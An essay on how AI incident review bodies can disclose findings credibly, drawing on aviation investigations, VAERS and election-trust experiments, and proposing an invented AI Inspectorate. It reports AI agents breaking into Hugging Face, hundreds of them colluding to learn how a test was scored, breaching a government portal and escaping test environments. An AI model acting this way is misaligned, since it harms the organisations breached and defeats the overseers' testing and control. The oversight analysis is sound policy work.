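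Incomplete data caused similar trouble two years later. The Center for Informed Public's *Rapid Research Memo November 8* (2024) describes a chart in which Kamala Harris had 20 million fewer votes than Joe Biden had received in 2020. Conservative commentators called the missing votes proof that Biden had cheated. But states were still counting, and about 10% of the national vote was uncounted two days after the chart appeared. Harris finished with about 75 million votes, roughly 6 million fewer than Biden's 81 million.

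The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), an open database run by two American health agencies, has a harder problem, because nobody has verified most of its entries. Anyone can report an illness or death that followed a vaccination, whether or not the vaccine caused it. The system exists to catch early signs of danger, as it did in April 2021, when six reports of a rare blood clot among nearly seven million recipients led the agencies to pause Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine.

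A death reported to VAERS after vaccination was not necessarily caused by the vaccine, though opponents of vaccination have often presented the number of these deaths as the number of people vaccines killed. If ten million older people, each with a 1% chance of dying in a given year, were injected with salt water, about 1,900 would die of other causes within seven days (10,000,000 × 0.01 × 7 ÷ 365). American rules required vaccination providers to report deaths after Covid vaccination whatever the cause, so the database could contain thousands of deaths even if the vaccine were harmless. To find out whether it is harmful, researchers need to compare vaccinated people with similar people who were not vaccinated.

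A public register of AI incidents would have the same weakness. Two companies might each have agents that carry out ten million tasks a year. One company monitors half of the tasks and reports 100 incidents, while the other monitors 2% and reports ten. If the monitored tasks are typical and the monitoring catches every incident, the first company had about 200 incidents in total and the second about 500. A newspaper that ranked the companies by reported incidents would wrongly rate the first as worse, and that company would learn to monitor less.

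An incident review body can publish each raw report with its status, such as "received", "confirmed" or "rejected", and give the number of tasks that each company ran and monitored. Keeping the reports secret would be worse, because outsiders could not notice patterns that officials had missed. The status labels should appear inside every chart and downloadable file, so that they remain when someone copies the material. Each correction should have its own entry with the old figure, the new one and the reason for the change.

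### How air accident investigators publish in stages

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, publishes facts long before it publishes conclusions, so it doesn't have to simply choose between speed and reliability. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. Over the next few days, the board's chair briefed reporters on what investigators had found. A month later, the board reported in its preliminary findings that four bolts that should have held the panel in place were missing, but it did not explain why.

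In August 2024 the board released thousands of pages of evidence, including interviews and factory records, and questioned Boeing at a two-day hearing. The members voted on the cause at a public meeting in June 2025, more than 17 months after the accident. They blamed Boeing for failing to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. The board released the full report soon afterwards.

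Releasing the evidence before the final report makes the conclusions easier to check. Investigators cannot quietly change the evidence to suit the report, and outsiders can see whether the report leaves out anything important. If the board had protected Boeing, it would have had to explain away records that everyone could read.

Manufacturers and airlines supply experts to an NTSB investigation, but only the board may release information from it. In June 2024 the board said Boeing had given journalists unpublished details and its own theory of the accident, and it cut off the company's access to the investigation's records. American law forbids the board to release cockpit sound recordings, although the board publishes a transcript of the relevant parts. The law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives witnesses one less reason to hide mistakes.

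No experiment appears to have measured whether this sequence raises public confidence, so the main reason to copy it is that it gives outsiders a chance to catch errors. It also costs money and needs skilled staff, and many countries fail to complete it. Countries typically publish a preliminary report after about 30 days, and international rules call for a final report within about a year. Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026) quotes Mark Searle, safety director of the airlines' trade association, who complained in November that final reports are published for only about half of the accidents investigated under those rules. China still has not published a final report on a 2022 crash.

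Hassan Shahidi, who heads the Flight Safety Foundation, said the usual excuse was a shortage of qualified investigators. Some cases are also politically sensitive because someone may have brought the aircraft down on purpose. AI incident review will have both problems, since few people can read an agent's logs expertly and some incidents will embarrass governments. A deadline alone will not produce reports. The aviation rules usefully add that a country that misses the one-year date should publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. AI changes so fast that an AI incident review body should issue such statements at least every three months.

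### What the public learned about AI incidents in 2026

AI has no equivalent of the NTSB, and companies have mostly disclosed incidents themselves. In the best-known incident, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July during an internal test. OpenAI confirmed the break-in a few days before 23 July, called it "unprecedented" and promised to keep sharing its findings, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

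METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. Those agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers. The number involved matters for judging the risk, because misbehavior by 700 agents is less likely to be a fluke than misbehavior by one, and it suggests a fault in how the company trained or supervised them.

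The Australian government waited much longer to hear about an incident. In June an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to the social services agency, which holds data on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach in August. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company did not tell his government until 10 September, when it sent its findings to a general email inbox. OpenAI confirmed the breach publicly on 23 September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

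Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Anthropic had also disclosed that its models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations, according to Smalley's *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (2026).

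| Incident | When it happened | Who disclosed it, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | July | OpenAI to the public in July, then METR to the public in August |
| Breach of the Australian portal | June | OpenAI to the government on 10 September and to the public on 23 September |
| OpenAI's 19 cases | Mostly May and June | OpenAI to the public, by 16 October |

The 19 cases are like entries in VAERS. OpenAI's agents may misbehave more than other companies' agents, or OpenAI may look harder for misbehavior and admit more of it. Readers cannot tell which without knowing how many tasks the agents ran, how many of those OpenAI checked, and how it chose which cases to publish. The count is no reason to think less of OpenAI than of a company that has published nothing.

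Many critics doubt that the companies have disclosed every incident. ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, wrote to Senate leaders in September that AI companies had "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". The groups did not name a hidden incident, and outsiders would struggle to find one. But the Australian breach supports their worry, because the government that owned the data learned of the breach only when the company chose to write.

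### What the reporting laws would have changed

California law gives AI developers 15 days to report an incident to the authorities, and starting in January, New York law gives them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline after discovery | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
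| Who receives the report | The state's emergency services office | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
| What reaches the public | A yearly summary that does not identify companies | A yearly report from the office |

Neither state requires a company to tell the public when it files a report, and California exempts the reports from public records requests. A short deadline therefore helps officials respond but does little to inform anyone else for months.

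In the Australian case, the length of the deadline could have decided whether OpenAI reported on time. OpenAI discovered the breach in August, so a rule requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery would have set a deadline of 3 September at the latest, and its message on 10 September would have been at least a week late. Under a 15-day rule, the same message would have been on time if OpenAI learned of the breach on or after 26 August. Neither rule would have shortened the gap between the breach in June and its discovery, because both deadlines run from discovery, which gives a company that monitors its agents poorly more time to report. Lawmakers could reduce this advantage by requiring each report to state when the incident began and why the company did not notice it sooner.

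The breach might not have qualified under California's law anyway. The state's definition covers a model that escapes its developer's control if somebody dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. A breach with minor direct effects could easily fall outside both. Short deadlines make a law with a narrow definition look stricter than it is. But a broad definition would bring in thousands of trivial reports, so there is a good case for requiring quick reports of serious incidents and a monthly count of lesser ones.

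Members of Congress have made several proposals for a body closer to the NTSB. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* on 18 November that, after a series of technology outages, members of both parties wanted a board to review cyber and AI incidents. Lawmakers also proposed safeguards for the federal government's own AI agents and closer coordination between the national cyber defence agency and technology companies.

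A bill that Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced in September shows how such a board could work. As Johnson describes it, the president would appoint five members for five-year terms and the Senate would confirm them, with no more than three from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would employ engineers and forensic specialists. It would investigate near misses as well as attacks, without assigning legal fault. Markey complained that "the public is learning critical details piecemeal" from companies with little incentive to disclose their failures.

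Markey's board would have the legal power that METR lacks, but it would cover only attacks on federal systems or critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is probably neither, so the attack on it, the best-known incident of the year, might fall outside the board's remit. A law creating a board should also require companies to keep their logs after an incident, so that the evidence survives until investigators arrive. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill from July, would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models in an emergency, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to act, according to Ted Lieu's office (*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

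The United States has already tried a similar body for cyberattacks. The government created the Cyber Safety Review Board in February 2022 to investigate serious incidents and advise officials and industry, according to ExecutiveGov. In 2024, after Chinese hackers had read American officials' email, the board published a report that strongly criticised Microsoft's security and faulted the company for leaving an inaccurate statement about the likely cause uncorrected for months. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating another Chinese attack. The board had criticised a powerful company, but it had no protection from the government that appointed it. Fixed terms like those in Markey's bill would help only if the president could not remove members at will.

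These bills may all fail. Smalley reports that 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, formed a caucus on AI safety in November and plan to have developers, outside experts and officials brief them after security incidents. But White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that members of a House subcommittee indicated at a hearing on 2 December that existing law might be enough.

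### Explaining delays before they happen

An incident review body will often have to say that it does not know yet. Experiments on elections suggest that a delay lowers trust even when nobody alleges wrongdoing. Lockhart, Gaudette and colleagues surveyed nearly 10,000 Americans in spring 2023 about the previous year's election for governor of Arizona (*Voters distrust delayed election results, but a prebunking message inoculates against distrust*, 2024). Everyone read that the Democrat had won, and a random half also read, truthfully, that news agencies had taken six days to call the race.

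Before reading this, half of each group had watched a 40-second video from Arizona's secretary of state, which explained that accurate results take time. This is prebunking, which means explaining a likely false claim or confusing event before people encounter it. The table shows the share of people in each group who trusted Arizona's election results "some" or "a lot".

| | Not told about the delay | Told about the delay |
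|---|---|---|
| No video | 66.7% | 60.2% |
| Video first | 69.1% | 64.1% |

News of the delay lowered trust by 6.5 percentage points among people who had not seen the video. Among people who saw both the news and the video, trust was 2.6 points lower than in the group that saw neither. By these figures, the video offset about 60% of the loss, although the abstract describes it as more than offsetting the loss.

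The word "inoculates" in the title is also too strong. Among people who had watched the video, the delay still lowered trust by 5 points, close to the 6.5 points among those who had not. Lockhart and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the video changed the effect of the delay. The video seems to have raised trust in general, including among people who never heard about a delay, which is still useful and cheap. Republicans lost the most trust from the delay, 9.6 points, and gained the most from the video, 7.5 points.

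An AI incident review body should tell the public, before any incident happens, what will look odd. It can explain on its website that early damage figures nearly always change, that investigators will go quiet while they interview witnesses, and that the final report will take about a year. People who first hear this after the figures have changed may take it for an excuse. But Venkatagiri and colleagues point out that nobody can prebunk every statistical oddity, so the body should concentrate on a few events that are almost certain to occur.

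### Correcting a claim that has already spread

The fact-checks that Berlinski and colleagues tested did not measurably repair the damage from accusations of fraud. Later results are more encouraging, particularly for corrections from people with a reason to say the opposite. *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) reports three survey experiments in the United States and Brazil.

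The first took place before the 2022 American midterms and included roughly 3,800 people. Some read about Republican judges and officials who had rejected Donald Trump's fraud claims. Others read a warning about false claims, followed by an explanation of election safeguards from the government's cyber defence agency. A control group read something unrelated.

In the control group, 71.8% said that Joe Biden was definitely or probably the rightful winner in 2020. The share was 76.1% among people who had read about the Republican officials and 75.4% among people who had read about the safeguards. The difference between the two messages was larger among Republicans, whose share was 32.5% in the control group, 43.8% with the message about the Republican officials and 38.5% with the message about the safeguards.

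When the researchers questioned people again in December and January, the corrections from Republican officials no longer had a detectable effect on most measures, but prebunking still reduced some beliefs about fraud. However, the later estimates did not differ measurably from the first ones, and many people had dropped out, so the study may have become too small to detect any remaining effect.

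The Brazilian experiment took place in February 2023, weeks after supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, stormed Congress. It had 2,949 participants, according to Pesquisa FAPESP. Confidence in the 2022 election was 56.6% in the control group, 64.2% among people who had read that Bolsonaro's allies accepted the result, and 63.4% among people who had read the election authority's account of its safeguards. The account of safeguards reduced beliefs about fraud more than the articles about Bolsonaro's allies did. The comparison was imperfect because one of the four articles meant to quote his allies quoted neutral observers instead.

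In the third experiment, described earlier and also run in the United States, belief in false statements fell slightly further without a warning than with one. The explanation of safeguards also significantly improved five of the six measures of confidence and beliefs about fraud when it came without a warning, but none when it came with one. However, the two versions differed reliably from each other on only one measure, so the evidence that warnings do harm is weak. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* cites a meta-analysis in which explanations that included a warning modestly improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable information.

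The plain explanation in this experiment also reduced false beliefs among Republicans without raising confidence among respondents overall. Republicans' belief in false statements about elections fell from 41.3% in the control group to 19.7% with the plain explanation. The share of all respondents who were confident in the 2022 election was 86.8% in both groups, but confidence was already high and had little room to rise. The fall in false belief matters more for warranted trust, and an oversight body that measures only confidence could miss a correction that worked.

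Democratic Erosion's *Correcting U.S. Election Misinformation* (2024) reviewed nine kinds of intervention and found no sign that prebunking or corrections after the event make people doubt true claims as well as false ones. Some officials worry about this effect, but they have little reason to stay silent because of it.

The AI equivalent of a Republican official who defends an election is someone whose known views would make people expect a different answer. If a rumour exaggerates the harm from an incident, a campaigner for stricter rules who has read the logs could rebut it. If a company's supporters claim that nothing happened, a respected engineer from the industry could confirm that something did. The review body should not pay these people or write their statements, because either would remove the reason to believe them.

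### A disclosure timetable for an invented incident

Northmere is an invented AI company. During an internal test, one of its agents gets into a hospital group's appointment records. Northmere's staff notice and call a national incident review body, which has the legal power to demand the company's logs.

| Time | What the body says | What it marks as unknown | What it withholds, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
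| First hour | Northmere reports that its agent entered a hospital group's records and that it has stopped the agent. The next update is at 6 p.m. | How many records, and whether the incident affected patient care | The hospital group's name, for a few hours, so that it can tell its staff first |
| First evening | The hospital group's name, a telephone number for patients, and an estimate of 2,000 to 50,000 records that will probably change | When the access began, and whether the agent entered other organisations | How the agent got in, because the hospitals have not closed the gap |
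| Day 3 | Which facts investigators have confirmed themselves and which rest on Northmere's word | Why the agent did it | Names of patients and junior staff, for privacy and safety |
| Day 15 | A dated timeline, a firmer count of records and a list of corrections | Whether Northmere could have stopped it sooner | Interview notes, so that witnesses cannot match their stories |
| Day 30 | A preliminary report with facts but no cause | The possible causes, and what evidence would decide between them | The way in, if other hospitals are still exposed, with a date for reviewing this |
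| Month 6 | The evidence file and a public hearing | Points on which witnesses or logs conflict | Passages that would help an attacker, which outside observers can read |
| Month 12 | A public vote and the final report, with causes, recommendations and dissents | What investigators could not establish | Only redactions that each have a reason and an end date |

The numbers of days are based on judgement rather than experiment. They are meant to fit around the state deadlines, so that the public hears the main facts no later than the regulators do. The body should publish updates when promised, even if there is no news, because a missed update invites speculation about what the body is hiding.

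A wide estimate on the first evening makes it easier for the body to revise the figure later. If it announces 2,000 records on Monday and 31,000 on Thursday, people will reasonably suspect that somebody tried to play the incident down. They can see 31,000 as an ordinary refinement if the body first gave a range and explained that investigators had read only a tenth of the logs.

The words "Northmere reports" in the first statement also matter, because at that point the body has only the company's account. Without them, the body would be presenting an interested party's claim as an official finding, and would have to answer for it if the claim were wrong.

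#### A false claim on day 2

On Tuesday a popular account posts that the agent switched off ventilators and killed three patients. Investigators think this is very unlikely because the appointment system is separate from the medical equipment, but the hospitals have checked only 210 of their 300 ventilators. The body should not call the claim false yet, but it can say that the hospitals have found no interference with those 210, will finish checking the other 90 by the next morning, and know of no death linked to the incident.

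On Wednesday the checks are complete and the body can say plainly that the claim is false. It should publish the list of checks without details that identify patients, and invite the nurses' union, which has criticised both the hospitals and Northmere, to inspect the records and make its own statement. The original post will probably still reach more people than the correction. The Atlanta footage showed how badly a false accusation can hurt individuals, so the body should also contact any hospital staff named in the post and offer them help.

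#### A true claim on day 9

The following week a former Northmere employee tells a newspaper that the company's monitoring system flagged the agent 12 days before anyone reported it, and that nobody acted. Northmere calls the story misleading. Investigators demand the alert records and find that the story is right, except that the alert came 11 days before the report.

The body's statement should begin with what is true: "An automatic alert flagged this agent 11 days before Northmere reported the incident. We have found no record that anyone acted on it. We do not yet know who saw it." Starting with the wrong number would be defensive. The body should add a dated correction at the top of its earlier statements, leave the old text visible, and give the correction as much prominence as the original announcement. It should not reveal or try to discover who spoke to the newspaper.

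The body also has to explain its own part in the failure. If investigators asked for the alert records in the first week and Northmere left this one out, the failure is mainly the company's, and the body should say so. If they never asked, the body should admit that and change its standard list of requests. Public trust in Northmere should fall after such a statement, and trust in the body may fall a little too, but an adviser who tried to prevent this would be protecting trust that neither had earned.

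Confirming damaging claims when they are true makes later denials more credible. Suppose 80% of the accusations that reach the body are false, and it always denies those. If it also denies 90% of the true ones, a denial raises the probability that an accusation is false only from 80% to about 82% (0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.90)). If it denies only 10% of the true ones, a denial raises the probability to about 98%. The public can learn how often the body denies true accusations only from cases like the one on day 9, so the body should keep a public list of every accusation it has answered, including those that turned out to be true.

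## A transparency plan for an AI oversight body, and a test of whether it works

Suppose a government sets up an AI Inspectorate that tests new models and reviews incidents. It has a budget of $10 million a year, like the American center, and tests about a dozen models annually. Unlike the American center, it can legally demand records from companies. A board of five votes on its findings.

Three outsiders observe the Inspectorate's work. Groups that want stricter control of AI choose one, groups that want lighter control choose another, and both agree on the third, a technical specialist. The three also form a review panel that reads whatever the Inspectorate withholds from the public, although only the specialist sees test answers that could help someone build a weapon. The panel cannot release secret material, but it can publish an objection to a redaction without permission.

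| Activity | Who sees it | When | In what form | What the Inspectorate withholds | Who checks the withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test plan | Everyone | Before the test, or at release if the model is still secret | A dated entry in a numbered register, with a hash of the full plan | Test questions and scoring keys | The panel, which reads the full plan |
| Test run | The panel | On randomly chosen days, and afterwards from the logs | Complete logs, with a second team rescoring a random sample | The logs | The panel and the second team |
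| Deliberation | Staff and board members at the time, everyone else later | A summary with the finding, the minutes after two years | Minutes, and a summary of the main disagreements | Names of junior staff | The panel, which compares the summary with the minutes |
| Finding | Everyone | A draft one week before the vote, the final version on the day | A one-page summary, a full technical report and a streamed vote | Weapon-related answers, unfixed flaws and trade secrets | The panel |
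| Dissent | Everyone | The same day as the finding | A signed page from any board member or observer | Only what the finding also withholds | The dissenter, who can disclose that the Inspectorate cut something |
| Incident notice | Everyone | Within hours, then at announced times | A short statement of the facts so far, who vouches for them, and what remains unknown | How the agent got in, and victims' names | The specialist the same day, the full panel within a week |
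| Final report | Everyone | About a year after the incident | Causes, recommendations and an evidence file | Passages that would help an attacker, each with a reason and an end date | The panel, which publishes any objections alongside the report |

The Inspectorate publishes its test plan before testing because an evaluator who has seen the results could change the verdict by choosing whether to allow one attempt or five. Observers attend test runs on random days because, when only some polling stations had webcams, Russian officials moved much of their fraud to the others. The Inspectorate issues an incident notice within hours and gives the time of the next update because news of a six-day delay lowered trust in Arizona's election results.

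Deliberations stay private for two years because members of the US Federal Reserve's committee asked fewer questions once they knew that transcripts would be published. According to Hansen and colleagues, the Bank of England had a similar compromise in 2014, when it published minutes of its meetings but no transcripts. They also cite earlier research in which the American committee's members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman once they knew about the transcripts. The Inspectorate gives dissent a regular place in its reports so that members can disagree without seeming rebellious.

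The finding comes with a full technical report because readers cannot check a bare verdict. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies' safety claims are often too vague to verify. If evaluators publish their evidence, other scientists can form their own views and tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to companies. Cotra works at METR and admits that its report on the Hugging Face break-in described the methods but left out the prompts and code. The Inspectorate should publish its prompts and code too, unless doing so would spoil a future test.

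### Redactions in the final report

An experiment on a plane crash shows how redactions can undermine a sound final report. Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues (2021), in *Classified or Coverup?*, asked 2,524 people to read about TWA Flight 800, an airliner that exploded after leaving New York in 1996. Investigators blamed a fuel tank explosion, while conspiracy theorists blamed a US Navy missile. One group then read three documents that supported the official explanation. Another group read the same text with added black boxes that looked like redactions but hid nothing. A control group read recipes instead.

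In the control group, 26% of people leaned towards the conspiracy theory, compared with 18% of those who saw the clean documents and 24% of those who saw the documents with black boxes. The boxes cancelled most of the documents' effect. In another experiment, participants read that the government had removed text to protect aviation safety and national security. This time the documents with boxes reduced belief in the conspiracy somewhat, but still less than the clean documents did.

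Giving a reason for a redaction is therefore not enough to remove suspicion. Instead of printing pages of black bars, the Inspectorate could write the report as continuous text and put a numbered list of removals at the front. Nyhan and colleagues did not test this format, and it would be dishonest without the list. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) has a useful model for the opening statement. It says that, except where noted, no participating company had redacted anything else important to METR's conclusions.

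A list will sometimes fall short, because some redactions are hard to describe clearly without giving away the secret, as METR found with Anthropic's. Someone independent therefore has to read the missing text. In March METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 and discussed the redactions in a public review. Anthropic gave METR this access voluntarily, whereas the Inspectorate's panel would have a right to it.

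The panel also needs a simple way to sort information by how confidential it is. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels, ranging from public material to facts about unreleased models. Only the researchers directly involved may know those facts, and they discuss them under codenames. The Inspectorate could probably manage with three levels: public, panel and specialist only.

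### Where to start on a small budget

Some of the strongest measures are also the cheapest, because they need rules rather than equipment. A sensible order would be:

1. Publish the register of tests, the access agreements and the staff's conflicts of interest. This takes a few days of staff time.
2. Write the rights of observers and dissenters into the founding rules. This costs almost nothing at the start, but a board with something to hide will resist it later.
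3. Pay a second team to rescore a random sample of logs. For the test with 500 hacking tasks, 29 logs were enough.
4. Pay the panel. Three people working 40 days a year at $1,000 a day would cost $120,000, or 1.2% of the budget.
5. Prepare for incidents by keeping someone on call and drafting the first notice in advance.
6. Stream hearings and votes, and keep the recordings.
7. Make short explanatory videos, but don't buy advertising, since the Houston campaign did not raise general confidence among sceptical voters.

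The plan leaves publicity until last because transparency raises trust only slightly on average, while the earlier measures would catch mistakes even if public trust stayed the same. If the money runs out after the third step, the Inspectorate should state in every report that no outsider has checked its redactions.

### A test with a good office and a bad one

To learn whether a transparency measure supports warranted trust, researchers have to test how it affects trust in an office that doesn't deserve it. They can randomly assign people to four groups. Two groups read about an office that behaves well, and the other two read about one that behaves badly. Within each pair, only one group sees the transparency measure. The measure supports warranted trust only if it raises trust in the good office more than in the bad one.

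Researchers who study misinformation face a similar problem. A lesson that makes people doubt false headlines can look like a success even if it makes them doubt true headlines just as much. *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (Guay, Berinsky and colleagues, 2023) recommends measuring whether a lesson widens the gap between belief in true and false headlines, then looking at each kind separately to see where the change came from.

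Here are two possible results for the Inspectorate, if half of the people who don't see the measure trust the office:

| Measure | Trust in the good office | Trust in the bad office | Difference between the effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decorative | 50% to 58%, a gain of 8 points | 50% to 57%, a gain of 7 points | 1 point |
| Informative | 50% to 56%, a gain of 6 points | 50% to 38%, a loss of 12 points | 18 points |

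A good office that considered only its own trust ratings would choose the decorative measure, which raises them by 8 points, over the informative one, which raises them by 6. Across equal numbers of good and bad offices, the decorative measure raises average trust by 7.5 points, while the informative one lowers it by 3. A minister who judged the measures by average trust would therefore drop the informative one, even though it is the one that works.

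The difference between the effects can also hide a rise in misplaced trust. Suppose a measure raises trust in the good office by 9 points and in the bad one by 3. People have become better at telling the offices apart, but more of them now trust the bad one. The measure is still worth having if a point of misplaced trust does twice as much harm as a point of deserved trust does good (9 − 2 × 3 = 3), but not if it does four times as much (9 − 4 × 3 = −3). Guay and colleagues advise researchers to register such weights before the experiment, so that they cannot pick the ones that suit the result.

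#### Making the bad office realistic

If researchers write a damning observers' report about the bad office, people will trust the office less, but the experiment will show only that they understood the report. A real bad office would try to hide its faults and might succeed.

The Inspectorate could get more realistic material from a rehearsal. Its staff run ten practice tests, and an outside team secretly spoils five of them, for example by dropping an unwelcome result or moving a threshold. Observers who don't know which five were spoiled do their normal work, and the survey participants read what they write. If the observers catch every fault, trust in the bad office might fall by 12 points. If they miss half, it would fall by only about 3 points (half of −12 plus half of +6), and the difference between the effects for the good and bad offices would shrink from 18 points to 9.

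People in the control groups should read what they would have read anyway, such as a press release and a news story. For the bad office, the story might mention a complaint from a former employee. At the end, the researchers should tell everyone that the office was invented.

The wording of the questions matters too. *Do survey questions spread conspiracy beliefs?* reports that a standard question about a conspiracy theory made people more likely to endorse the theory a week later, but a question that also offered an innocent explanation did not. A survey could therefore ask whether the office is more likely to have cut a passage to protect hospitals or to protect the company. The main question should be whether people trust a particular finding. Researchers should ask it again at least a week later, because the election security video no longer had a detectable effect after a week.

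### How many people the test needs

The power of a study is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and test at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. For this, the true effect has to be 2.8 times its standard error, a measure of how much an estimate varies by chance, as Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains. When about half of people say they trust the office, the standard deviation of their answers is 0.5. For an effect of 5 percentage points, the calculation begins with

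(2.8 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05)² = 784

Comparing two groups combines the random error of two averages, so each group needs 2 × 784 = 1,568 people, or about 1,570. Comparing two effects combines the random error of four averages, so each of the four groups needs 4 × 784 = 3,136, or about 3,140, and the whole test needs about 12,560 people. If a polling firm charged $3 per person, the test would cost about $38,000.

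Putting only 1,570 people in each of the four groups would be too few, because the power would fall to 51% by the calculation on the research methods blog Data Colada. Checking separately whether each office's effect is statistically significant would also mislead researchers, as it could have done in Sjoberg's webcam study. With groups of 1,570, a gain of 5 points for the good office would be significant and a gain of 3 points for the bad one would not, but chance could easily produce the 2-point difference between them.

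Detecting a difference half as large, 2.5 points, would take four times as many people, about 12,500 per group. Detecting an 18-point difference would take only about 240 per group, so the Inspectorate could start with a pilot study of about 1,000 people. But the pilot could not show that a measure is decorative, because its estimate of the difference would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way. In the full test the margin is about 3.5 points, so an estimate of 1 point would make a difference much larger than 4.5 points unlikely.

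If both control groups read the same text, they differ only by chance, so researchers can save money by directly comparing the two groups that saw the measure. This takes about 1,570 people in each group. But ten rehearsal cases may not be typical, and recruiting more people will not fix that. If trust varies a lot from case to case, the money is better spent on another rehearsal.

### Why a field experiment is still needed

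Outside a survey, most of the public will never see an observer's statement. If only one person in ten reads it, an 18-point difference becomes 1.8 points, and detecting that smaller difference would take about 24,000 people in each of four groups. The Inspectorate should still run the survey first, because it is quicker and cheaper, and there is little point in distributing a statement that has no effect even on people who read it.

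The field experiment would use the panel's real statements, some of which will be more critical than others, because nobody can ask the Inspectorate to behave badly. Each time the panel issues a statement, the Inspectorate could send it directly to a random half of a list of local reporters, union officers, councillors and legislators' staff, who are more likely to read it than the average voter. A month later, a university would ask everyone on the list whether they trusted the finding the statement was about. Over several years, researchers could compare the two halves to see whether the statements raised trust after sound tests and lowered it after faulty ones.

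The other half of the list could still find the statements online, which would make the measured effect smaller. A sound test may also get more or less news coverage than a faulty one. Even so, a result from people who were free to ignore the statement would be much better evidence of its effect in ordinary life than another survey.

### Warning signs after launch

#### Observers never report faults

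If the observers find no faults, the office may be excellent, or the observers may be careless, too friendly or looking in the wrong place. If one test in ten has a fault worth reporting, competent observers would have about a 5% chance of finding nothing wrong in 29 tests, which is more than two years' work for the Inspectorate. Planting a known fault would show much sooner whether the observers can catch one.

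If the observers miss it, the Inspectorate should check their training and access, and change how it appoints and pays them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested such changes at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors by lot and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Another team repeated some of their readings without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

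These changes made false passes 80% less likely, and the plants polluted less. Because the changes were introduced as a package, it is not possible to tell which one mattered most. The Inspectorate could copy most of the package by choosing its specialist by lot from a list that both camps accept and paying all three observers from a fund it does not control.

Government funding is a tie to look for, as well as payment from companies. METR refuses donations even from employees of the leading AI companies, but its funders include the UK AI Security Institute. If the British government created an inspectorate and METR observed it, METR would be watching part of a government that helps fund it.

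#### Trust does not fall after a proven failure

Suppose the Inspectorate clears a model, and an incident later proves that the Inspectorate misread its own results. If measured trust hardly changes, pollsters should ask whether people have heard about the mistake. The polls may also have missed a real fall in trust, because two polls of 1,000 people each cannot reliably detect a change smaller than about 6 points.

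If few people have heard about the failure, the Inspectorate should put it at the top of its website and its next finding, and brief journalists on it. If people have heard about it but see no reason to trust the Inspectorate less, its summary should list the earlier findings that used the same method and mark them as unconfirmed. It is reasonable for trust to stay somewhat steady, since an office that finds and publishes its own mistake has shown honesty as well as incompetence.

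#### Only supporters watch

The Republicans who toured Maricopa County's election offices arrived with fairly high trust, and the Inspectorate's hearings could easily attract a similar audience. The Inspectorate can check by asking viewers how much they trusted it beforehand. More publicity would probably bring in more supporters, so the Inspectorate would do better to let sceptical groups host a hearing and question the staff. It could also invite members of the public at random and pay their expenses. If sceptics still stay away, it should spend less on live broadcasts, keep the recordings, and rely more on the observer the sceptics chose.

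#### Staff move decisions off the record

Shorter meetings, unanimous votes and minutes that give decisions without arguments are signs that the real discussion is happening elsewhere. Recording more would probably push it further out of view. The Inspectorate should instead give staff more room to talk privately, but require a written reason for any decision that changes a test, a finding or a redaction. Such a decision would not take effect without one. Each month the panel could pick a few decisions at random and trace them back through the documents and the people involved.

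### Whether a sound office should ignore its ratings

A director might object that the Inspectorate's job is to be competent, honest and independent, and that whether to trust it is for other people to decide. Trust ratings can change with the party in power. An office that watches them closely will be tempted to delay bad news or soften a finding, and any money it spends on surveys could have paid for better tests.

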